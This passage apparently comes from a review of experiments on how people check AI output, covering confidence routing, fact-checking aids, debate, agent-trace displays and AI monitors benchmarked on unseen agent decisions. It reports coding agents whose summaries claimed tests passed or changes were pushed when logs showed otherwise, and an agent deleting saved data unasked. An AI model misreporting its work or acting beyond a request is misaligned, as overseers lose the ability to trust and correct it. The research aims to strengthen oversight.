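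Even the 20 good highlights can do harm if the reviewer checks only those claims because the rest look safe. A reviewer with time for 50 checks would find five errors on average by choosing claims at random, but only four by checking just the highlighted ones. Checking the highlighted claims and then 30 of the others would find 6.25. The unmarked claims still have an error rate of 7.5%, far above the 0.9% at which a five-minute check stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example with costly errors.

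Real confidence marks can be about this weak. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that highlights the facts an AI answer draws on. A second model rated each highlight, to keep the highlights from making people trust wrong answers. It gave low confidence to 14% of highlights in wrong answers and 6% in right ones, and high confidence to 73% of those in wrong answers and 79% in right ones. If one answer in ten were wrong and answers had similar numbers of highlights, only about 20% of low-confidence highlights would be in wrong answers, compared with about 9% of high-confidence ones. A high rating would therefore provide almost no reassurance.

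Highlights work much better when they fall on the actual error. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to use an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. On the comparison that the AI tended to get wrong, 26% chose correctly without highlights. That rose to 53% when the tool marked low-confidence measurements in red, and to 58% when it also marked high-confidence ones in green. People who saw the colours were more likely to search again before deciding.

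The researchers set up this task so that the AI's mistakes would have low confidence. They gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the difficult comparison, so participants rarely saw a wrong figure in green. The results show that people will act on an accurate warning, but not what they do when a wrong figure is marked green. Even with accurate warnings, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

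A reviewer can guard against confident errors by using some checks on unmarked claims. In the version with 20 highlights, checking 15 highlighted claims and five unmarked ones finds 3.4 errors on average, compared with four from checking all 20 highlighted claims. But it gives the reviewer about a one in three chance of finding at least one of the six errors that the highlights missed.

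## Experiments on AI help with checking AI answers

With confidence highlights, reviewers choose which claims to check. Confidence routing instead sends them only the cases the AI is unsure about. They can also get help from the same AI.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences that the Gemini chatbot had written in reply to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

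Their fact-checking AI, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotes, explains what the quotes imply and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

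### Sending doubtful sentences to people

The AI was more accurate than people recruited online who worked without AI. It was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time. Their majority vote, with five or six ratings per sentence, was right for 80.6% (an appendix to the paper gives 84.7%).

But the AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people improves overall accuracy by

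share of sentences sent × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them).

Here the gain is 280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%), or about 1.6 percentage points, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a later run, people who could see the evidence the AI had found were 84.5% accurate on the same 280 sentences. With that figure, the formula gives a gain of 3.5 points and an accuracy of 91.2%, or 91.3% in the paper's own calculation.

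| Who judges the doubtful sentences | 1,638 confident sentences | 280 doubtful sentences | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | about 92% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People without help | about 92% | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People with the AI's evidence | about 92% | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Nobody reviews the confident sentences, which contain about 125 of the AI's 236 errors, so even perfect reviewers could not have raised overall accuracy above 93.5%.

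The improvement also took more than 100 hours of judging, with about six ratings for each of the 280 sentences and 15 ratings an hour. This removed about 69 errors, so each took over an hour and a half to remove. That is worthwhile if an error wastes ten hours, as in the earlier example, but not if it wastes 30 minutes.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. A range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

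### Evidence without a verdict

To find out which kind of help works best, Jain and colleagues split a new round of raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right about the doubtful sentences. The 45% figure is inferred from the others.

| What raters saw | All doubtful sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
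|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Of the kinds of help tested, only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved raters' overall accuracy. They made raters more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict led raters to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. This is overreliance in the strict sense, because raters with no help did better on the sentences the AI got wrong.

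Raters who saw only the AI's verdict and a confidence figure also over-relied on the AI, even though its confidence was low on all these sentences and the screen warned them that the AI could be wrong. Raters who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

The evidence may have done no harm because the AI can reach a wrong verdict from good quotes. A rater who sees only the quotes has to draw their own conclusion, which may be right. But the researchers sorted sentences by whether the AI's verdict was wrong, not by the quality of its quotes, so the experiment does not show how well people cope with misleading quotes.

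The best help also depends on how often the AI is right. If raters always behaved as they did here, adding the reasoning and verdict would beat showing evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI would do better without the rater, so showing the verdict could be the best option only in the narrow range between the two.

Quoted evidence improved people's judgments. People who saw search results without selected quotes did about as well as people with no help, and may have ignored the results. Every kind of help made rating slower.

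A bonus of an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right did not significantly improve overall accuracy or reduce overreliance, whereas higher pay did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments. This may be because extra effort spent checking a doubtful factual claim does not turn up anything as clear as a maze route that crosses a wall.

### How much of the gain was practice

The 89.3% and 91.3% figures came from different rounds of the study. People from earlier rounds could take part in the round with evidence, so some raters in that round had more practice than the unaided raters they were compared with.

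In a third wave, unaided raters were individually right about 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave and slightly better than second-wave raters had done with evidence. When these practised, unaided raters decided the doubtful sentences by majority vote, overall accuracy was 90.3%. Showing raters evidence raised it to only 90.5%, a difference that may be due to chance. Individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences fell to 70.0% when raters saw the AI's full output and its confidence.

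The second wave gives the fairest estimate of what evidence adds, because all ten groups worked over the same period. Evidence improved individual accuracy by six points on the doubtful sentences, which equals about 0.9 points across all 1,918 sentences. Practice and other differences between the rounds may therefore account for more than half of the 2.0-point increase from 89.3% to 91.3%. However, majority voting can magnify a small gain in individual accuracy, so evidence may have contributed more than 0.9 points to the increase.

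Experienced raters may have learned to find the same evidence themselves. Someone who checks an AI report once a month is probably more like the raters in the second wave than those in the third.

### A wider range of tasks

Jain was also lead author of a follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which tried routing on other kinds of question. It used 1,886 questions from nine datasets covering expert knowledge, factual search, long documents and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and more than 420 people recruited online answered questions without AI help. The researchers left one dataset out of the routing tests because the AI got 98.3% of it right.

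On the 952 test questions from the other eight datasets, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing method reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The researchers estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small. By comparison, a test with the usual threshold has about a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect.

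People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions. Sending only those questions to people would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The actual routing achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain. The AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, and on the deception questions it predicted correctness no better than chance.

Unlike in the DeepMind study, people also did worse than the AI on the questions the AI was least sure about. On 122 such questions, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people 28.4%, so sending all of these questions to people would have lowered overall accuracy.

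Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on these questions. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation for each, raised their accuracy to 38.3%. This was higher than the AI's own score, but by less than one question out of 122. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly, though the smaller rise may be due to chance. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right.

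The other method split each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered the ones the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 10 points on factual search questions and 25 on questions about long documents, but lowered it by 42 on graduate-level science questions. The 122 questions were spread over eight datasets, so each result is based on a small number of questions.

Splitting the question into smaller ones did not help detect deception. In one example, the AI divided a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the chatbot in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An AI that prepares a checklist for its reviewer could also leave out the important question, and the reviewer could complete every item without considering it.

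### When people see only a probability

Economists at MIT and Purdue University tested how people use an AI's confidence when it comes with no evidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid about 1,500 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and also saw a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The estimate came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access.

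Let x be that probability and V(x) the share of such statements that people judge correctly after seeing it. Simply going with the AI would be right max(x, 1 − x) of the time, so the AI should decide whenever

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x).

When the AI's probability was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time and the AI would be right 50% of the time, so people should decide. When it was 0.81, people were right 79% of the time, slightly less often than if they had followed the AI. The AI did better than people whenever its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69.

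People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave even odds. This is the best strategy in models where checking takes effort, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort barely affected the quality of people's own findings. Overconfidence in those findings was a bigger problem. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while getting people to weigh the AI's estimate properly would have added only 0.1.

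The researchers used these results to design several policies and tested them on a second group of about 2,000 people. The times below are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero.

| Policy | Accuracy | Reviewer time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
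| AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Routing was more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help, and it took less than half the time. The bottom row shows the recommended policy, though showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. In the cases that reach people, that probability is always close to even odds, so they learn little from seeing it.

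The DeepMind results lead to a similar policy. In both studies, the AI decides the cases where its confidence in its verdict is above roughly two thirds. The studies differ in what people see on the remaining cases. This matters because quotes from the web can give a reviewer new information, which a probability of 55% hardly does.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested a simpler display for cases where people must make every decision. It showed one of only three probabilities, and people were right 72.5% of the time, about as often as with exact figures. Designers who have to show confidence can therefore probably round it heavily.

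### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Searching for evidence doesn't always help, even when people have plenty of time. *Confirmation bias* describes an experiment in which 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

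After about 16 hours of research each, participants judged AI answers correctly 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every answer. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4, and were right 73% of the time. Experts judged that only about 40% of those points were likely to help.

Participants reported their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it and after their research. On average, research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in a later group who earned $15 for each right answer. But confidence rose less overall for wrong answers than for right ones, so participants were not following the AI blindly.

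The researchers blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes. An argument for a wrong legal answer may contain five true statements and one bad inference. Someone who confirms the five statements may feel they have verified the answer.

This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because the questions may have been misleading even to people who hadn't seen the AI's answer. Ten people who did the same research without AI were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the AI's answer first does harm.

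The paper also re-examines a more optimistic 2022 result from Samuel Bowman and colleagues, who reported that people who chatted with a language model answered exam-style and reading questions better than either people or the model alone. In the reanalysis, people sent more messages on exam questions they ended up getting wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). A repeat of the experiment showed a larger gap (5.8 against 3.6), but the reading questions showed no such pattern.

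People may therefore have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, without finding many of its mistakes by questioning it. Harder questions could also produce both longer conversations and more errors, so the reanalysis doesn't prove this. If this explanation is right, participants were doing confidence routing based on their own confidence instead of the AI's. That stops working once the model can correctly answer nearly every question its users can.

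### Critiques and debates

Another approach is to have an AI argue against an answer to show the reviewer what might be wrong with it. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of code produced by ChatGPT. Making it report more real bugs also made it report more nonexistent ones. People working with CriticGPT included fewer nonexistent bugs in their critiques than the model did alone, but, as Jain and colleagues note, these teams did not outperform the model. OpenAI faced the same trade-off with its later code reviewer and favoured precision over catch rate.

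In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, partly as a way to train models. The hope is that when one debater makes a false argument, the other will expose flaws the judge would have missed.

Early results were mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review past work and report that debate worked better than hearing from a single AI when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. In the DeepMind study, raters who saw the AI's full output for both verdicts judged 64.9% of the doubtful sentences correctly, compared with 67.3% for raters with no help. Those shown both verdicts had twice as much text to read as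 any other group, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides.

In one of the *Confirmation bias* experiments, 192 people chatted with an AI about similar legal, medical and Lojban questions. Half first read arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison and found no significant improvement overall.

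In a more direct test by Carro and colleagues, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known technologies, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only funded early research. Each copy made three arguments of up to 100 words. Human judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

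The improvement with debate was statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The percentages fit 92 judgments, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. With so few judgments, 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. The debate group also started ten points lower than the group that heard from a single AI, so it had more room to improve.

Combining judges' votes, with some weighted more than others, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This looks more promising, but it takes several people's time on each question.

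In practice, a reviewer could ask the AI which answer it believes and accept that. The single AI in this study argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, so always accepting its answer would be right only half the time. *Confirmation bias* reported in 2025 that no published test with human judges had shown an oversight method doing better than hearing a leading model argue for the answer it believed. The debate experiment doesn't make that comparison either.

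### Why the results differ

In the three routing studies, the AI was more accurate than people overall. They differ in who did better where the AI was unsure.

| | AI alone | People alone | Best combination | AI, where unsure | People, where AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 91.3% | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 73.3% | 68.9% | 74.9% | 50% | 62% |
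| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | 37.7% | 28.4% |

The figures for Agarwal and colleagues in the last two columns are for statements where the AI gave even odds.

The task explains much of the difference. People checking single facts could look them up, while the AI in the MIT experiment could not. Many of the questions GPT-5-mini got wrong needed specialist knowledge that people recruited online also lacked. Specialists might have got far more of the difficult science questions right. In the Vaccaro meta-analysis, likewise, combinations of people and AI did best on tasks where people were better than the AI.

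Routing also requires confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. An AI that is right 69% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 69% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone choose which answers to check. Xu and colleagues recalibrated their AI's confidence before routing, but recalibration could not add information that the original scores lacked.

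Whether people can check the evidence directly also seems to matter. A quote can settle whether strawberries contain vitamin C, but a contract law question may depend on how several true statements fit together. This matches Fok and Weld's argument about verification. But the comparison across studies is only suggestive, because no experiment here varied how checkable the evidence was while keeping everything else the same.

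A team that wants to use routing can measure the values in the last two columns of the table on its own work, and should repeat the measurement whenever the AI or the reviewers change. Suppose a newer fact-checking AI still doubted 280 sentences but was right on 75% of them. Sending those sentences to the first-wave raters, who were right 71.3% of the time, would lower overall accuracy by about half a percentage point.

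## Experiments on reviewing the work of AI agents

In most of the experiments so far, people judged one answer or statement at a time. An agent takes many actions before it answers, and any of them may have gone wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people give an agent a question that looks like simple arithmetic. A family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, plans to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. How much would they save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets?

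The answer depends on details that the question doesn't specify. Ticket prices vary by day, and Washington residents pay different prices. If the agent guesses the price of a child's ticket $5 too low, the calculated saving over four visits is $20 too low but looks just as precise as a correct one.

An early assumption like this affects every later step, even if the agent does those steps correctly. The reviewer has to find it in a long trace of clicks, searches and page loads. Some mistakes are not in the trace at all. If an agent never looks for a resident price, a reviewer could check every action and find nothing wrong.

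The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser for its user. It shows its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions and a series of screenshots. Users can also watch the browser and take over. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company ran the aquarium task and two other tasks.

Ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. A prompt from Magentic-UI alerted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

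This scoring was generous because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else. It measures what the participant and the agent achieved together rather than how often participants spotted problems, since someone could spot a problem and still fail to fix it.

The other tasks went better. One of nine attempts to order a pizza failed, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, but the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible.

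Many participants looked mainly at the final answer or opened the trace only when something seemed wrong. This can catch an absurd total but not a plausible estimate of a ticket price. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

### Long traces and short reports

Participants called the trace verbose and repetitive. Reviewers could read a summary instead, and most agents already write one when they finish. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these summaries with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median summary contained four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven.

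Leaving out most of an agent's actions can be reasonable. In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers went through the traces of 96 web tasks and marked the steps someone would need to check the answer. They marked only about three steps in 12. The rest were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

An agent's report can leave out facts that the reviewer needs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a report that claimed "All tests pass" when the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another report claimed that the agent had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no such command. A hand check of 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle found no supporting action for 63 of them. The share across all reports is probably lower, because this sample excluded the claims that the rules could settle.

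Reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. The measure compares only the order of six broad kinds of action, so it doesn't show that these reports were false. But it suggests that a summary is a poorer guide to what the agent did when the agent hasn't followed its plan. In the aquarium task, the plan would include finding the youth price, and a report that followed the plan could easily omit that the agent had made the price up.

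Reviewers also can't reliably identify a bad session by how much the agent's report leaves out. When developers later changed or removed the agent's code, its reports had omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of its actions than when they kept it. The reviewer therefore has a full trace that takes too long to read and a summary that may not show the mistake. In interviews, developers say they rely on summaries and spot checks.

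### Flowcharts, citations and requirement lists

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried three displays between these extremes, which they made by hand from the agent's traces. A *flowchart* shows the main actions as linked boxes. A *citation* summary explains the answer in a paragraph, and clicking an underlined phrase opens the screenshot behind it. A *specification* lists the requirements a correct answer must meet and the assumptions the agent made. For the aquarium question, it would include the requirement that the calculation cover four visits and the assumption that the family lives outside Washington.

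Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished outputs were correct. Each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong outputs and one with a correct output. The aquarium question illustrated the designs but was not one of the tasks. The times below include thinking aloud and writing answers.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
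| Right outputs judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Time on wrong outputs | 7.1 minutes | 4.9 minutes | 9.0 minutes |
| Time on right outputs | 5.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Time on all outputs | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best on wrong outputs, but the design may not be the reason. Each figure in the first row comes from 23 judgments of two tasks, and some tasks may have been easier than others. The flowchart and the specification differ by six judgments (9 correct against 15), and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Participants could answer that they had too little information. The researchers counted that answer as correct for both wrong outputs in the citation design, but for only one of the two in each of the other designs.

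The specification also took the longest overall, which matters when reviewers have a fixed amount of time. Per hour spent on wrong outputs, people caught about 6.4 errors with citations, 4.3 with specifications and 3.3 with flowcharts. But if only one output in ten were wrong, reviewers would spend most of each hour on correct outputs, and the ranking would change: they would catch 0.47 errors per hour with specifications, 0.43 with flowcharts and 0.34 with citations. These estimates are rough because the time for correct outputs comes from a single task per design. Still, they show that a display should also let reviewers accept correct outputs quickly.

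People who accepted a wrong output often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a particular risk with a flowchart, where "find the youth price" looks like a sensible step whether the agent found the price or guessed it. But participants also struggled without the process. They went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart, and twice with citations.

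On average, participants liked the original interface, which showed the full trace, the least of the four. But the eight people who ranked the interfaces by how well they supported checking put it first. People may know that the detail is useful and still not want to read it.

They particularly liked the list of assumptions, and one praised the specification for showing what the agent had failed to find. A list of assumptions can reveal some of the work an agent did not do. If it includes "the family lives outside Washington", the reviewer can tell that the agent used only one set of prices, without having to notice that a search is missing from the trace.

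### Faster checks that caught no more errors

The final study combined the requirement and assumption lists with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the output contradicted it. Clicking an item scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four outputs with this screen and four with the plain trace, spending about five minutes at most on each output. Half of the outputs were wrong. The counts below are inferred from the published averages.

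| | Plain trace | Trace with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All outputs judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right output (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong output (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small rise in overall accuracy came entirely from people judging correct outputs more accurately. They caught the same number of errors with both screens, but 15% faster with the lists. They were also more confident with the lists when they missed an error. With the plain trace, people were clearly less confident after accepting a wrong output than after accepting a correct one. With the lists, they were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence no longer helped identify which decisions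 needed a second look.

The green ticks may be part of the problem. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly stated that it had been met. A tick based on an independent check would be stronger evidence. Many participants also spent their time on parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium task, for example, a participant might confirm that the subtraction was correct without noticing that both prices were wrong.

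With only 24 wrong outputs per screen, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%. Reliably detecting an improvement from 54% to 70% would take about 140 wrong outputs per screen, or about 70 participants in this design. The study was therefore too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. The time saving might be due to chance, and the rise in confidence after missed errors is barely statistically significant. Small studies like these are more useful for learning how people make mistakes than for ranking designs.

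A different interface, HANSEL, produced a similar pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation. HANSEL picks out the web pages an agent relied on and opens them as live pages, with the agent's searches and filters still applied and the relevant parts highlighted. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had to supply the right answer. The ordinary interface used for comparison provided source links and a step-by-step trace.

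On correctly answered tasks, people took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it, a statistically significant difference. They were right 82.1% of the time with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, but this difference could be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they gave the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 without it. Average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not that it had carried them out correctly.

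At these speeds, someone with ten minutes could check 4.6 answers instead of 3.6, unless their greater confidence led them to stop early. HANSEL selects only from pages the agent visited, so it cannot show a page the agent should have opened but didn't. But when an agent answers from memory, HANSEL shows no evidence pages, which is a useful warning.

### Where programmers' checks broke down

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what people did when they missed errors. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and contained an error that the tests did not catch in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

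In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, but the faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero and the faulty version would return $50. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors that had usable results. The researchers traced how far each review got.

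| Where the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the error another way | 2 |

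In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced any evidence of the error. Most of these participants did check something (asking the agent to "check the code" counted as a general check), so a screen that recorded only whether people had checked would have looked reassuring. The other nine misses happened after the participant had produced the evidence, so these programmers fixed only 26 of the 35 errors for which they had evidence. Lijo's simulated reviewers corrected every error once they had looked at a line that exposed it.

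The catch rate differed widely from error to error. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 noticed that the program merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". A test with seeded errors can therefore make reviewers look good or bad depending on which errors it contains.

People spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed a silent error and 5.8 minutes when they missed one. The repair itself presumably took some of the extra five minutes, so longer checks would not necessarily have caught the missed errors. People who fixed the error also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

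After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. The share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of their checks addressed the specific requirements of the task. Everyone got the feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success can end the effect of a failure, though the 11 cases came from only six people. Participants also fixed roughly 40% of silent errors whether these came before or after the visible failure. If the failure had made them more careful and the effect had then worn off, the rate should have returned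 to about 40%, not fallen to 9%. Either the success made people unusually careless, or chance exaggerated the drop.

### Confidence as a signal

In 34 of the 43 tasks where people missed the silent error (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.12 when people missed the error and 4.30 when they fixed it. The averages hardly changed in the second round, after people had seen their results (3.94 and 4.22). An organisation that rechecked only the work its reviewers felt unsure about would have let most of these errors through.

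Programming experience mattered more than confidence in fixing silent errors. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. People who often gave agents multi-step work did no better than those who rarely did.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was a somewhat better way to tell whether they had caught an error than asking how confident they were. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost one point higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. Because people used the scale differently, a rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The ratings might also stop being informative if an employer rewarded high scores. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably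 distinguish the errors people caught from those they missed.

### Monitors that look for unseen choices

The researchers at Microsoft wrote their lists of requirements and assumptions by hand. A product would need software to find the choices worth listing. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI monitors can do this for software projects. The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each.

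- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a project's description but leaves the code unchanged. The monitor has to find important behaviors that the description no longer settles, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
- **SilentSwap** makes five changes to the code that contradict the description but still pass the existing tests. For example, a program might accept answers with a similar meaning when the description requires an exact match.
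- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions and stops each one just before the user objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The monitor has to identify the decision that the user should have had a chance to confirm.

The team tested eight models, first with the raw code or session record and then with a method that organises the evidence. For a session, this method groups each user request with the agent's actions and responses, and separates the current task from earlier ones. It uses fixed rules and no AI. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and each range covers all eight models. Two language models assigned the scores in the first three rows.

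| Part | What the score measures | Raw record | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the missing requirements | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Explaining what changed | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Naming the decision to confirm | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

Organising the evidence usually helped, but even the best monitor missed many consequential choices. Newer models may do better. FeedbackTrace covers only decisions that a user eventually objected to, so it leaves out those that nobody noticed. The other two parts partly fill this gap, because the researchers knew what they had removed or changed.

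Every example in the main test contained something that warranted the user's attention, so Sun and colleagues ran a second test, with three of the models, in which half of the examples did not. The table shows the FeedbackTrace results with organised evidence. The last column gives the calculated precision if one session in ten contained a decision worth raising.

| Monitor | Catch rate | False alarms | Precision at one in ten |
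|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 27% |

GPT-5.6 Luna has by far the highest catch rate, but mostly because it raises an alarm about nearly everything. Only GLM-5.3 exceeds the 21% break-even precision from the earlier example of a warning that could save an hour. The real precision could be lower, because this test counted any alarm on the right session as a catch, even if the alarm was about the wrong decision.

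Showing evidence to a person or a model does not ensure that they will see why it matters. Most of the monitors' failures came after they had the relevant evidence. For the same three models, this was true of 74–81% of failures on SpecGAP and 69–77% of the failures to locate a change on SilentSwap. It was true of every failure on FeedbackTrace, because the monitor receives the whole session. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were in a similar position, with the faulty code open in front of them.

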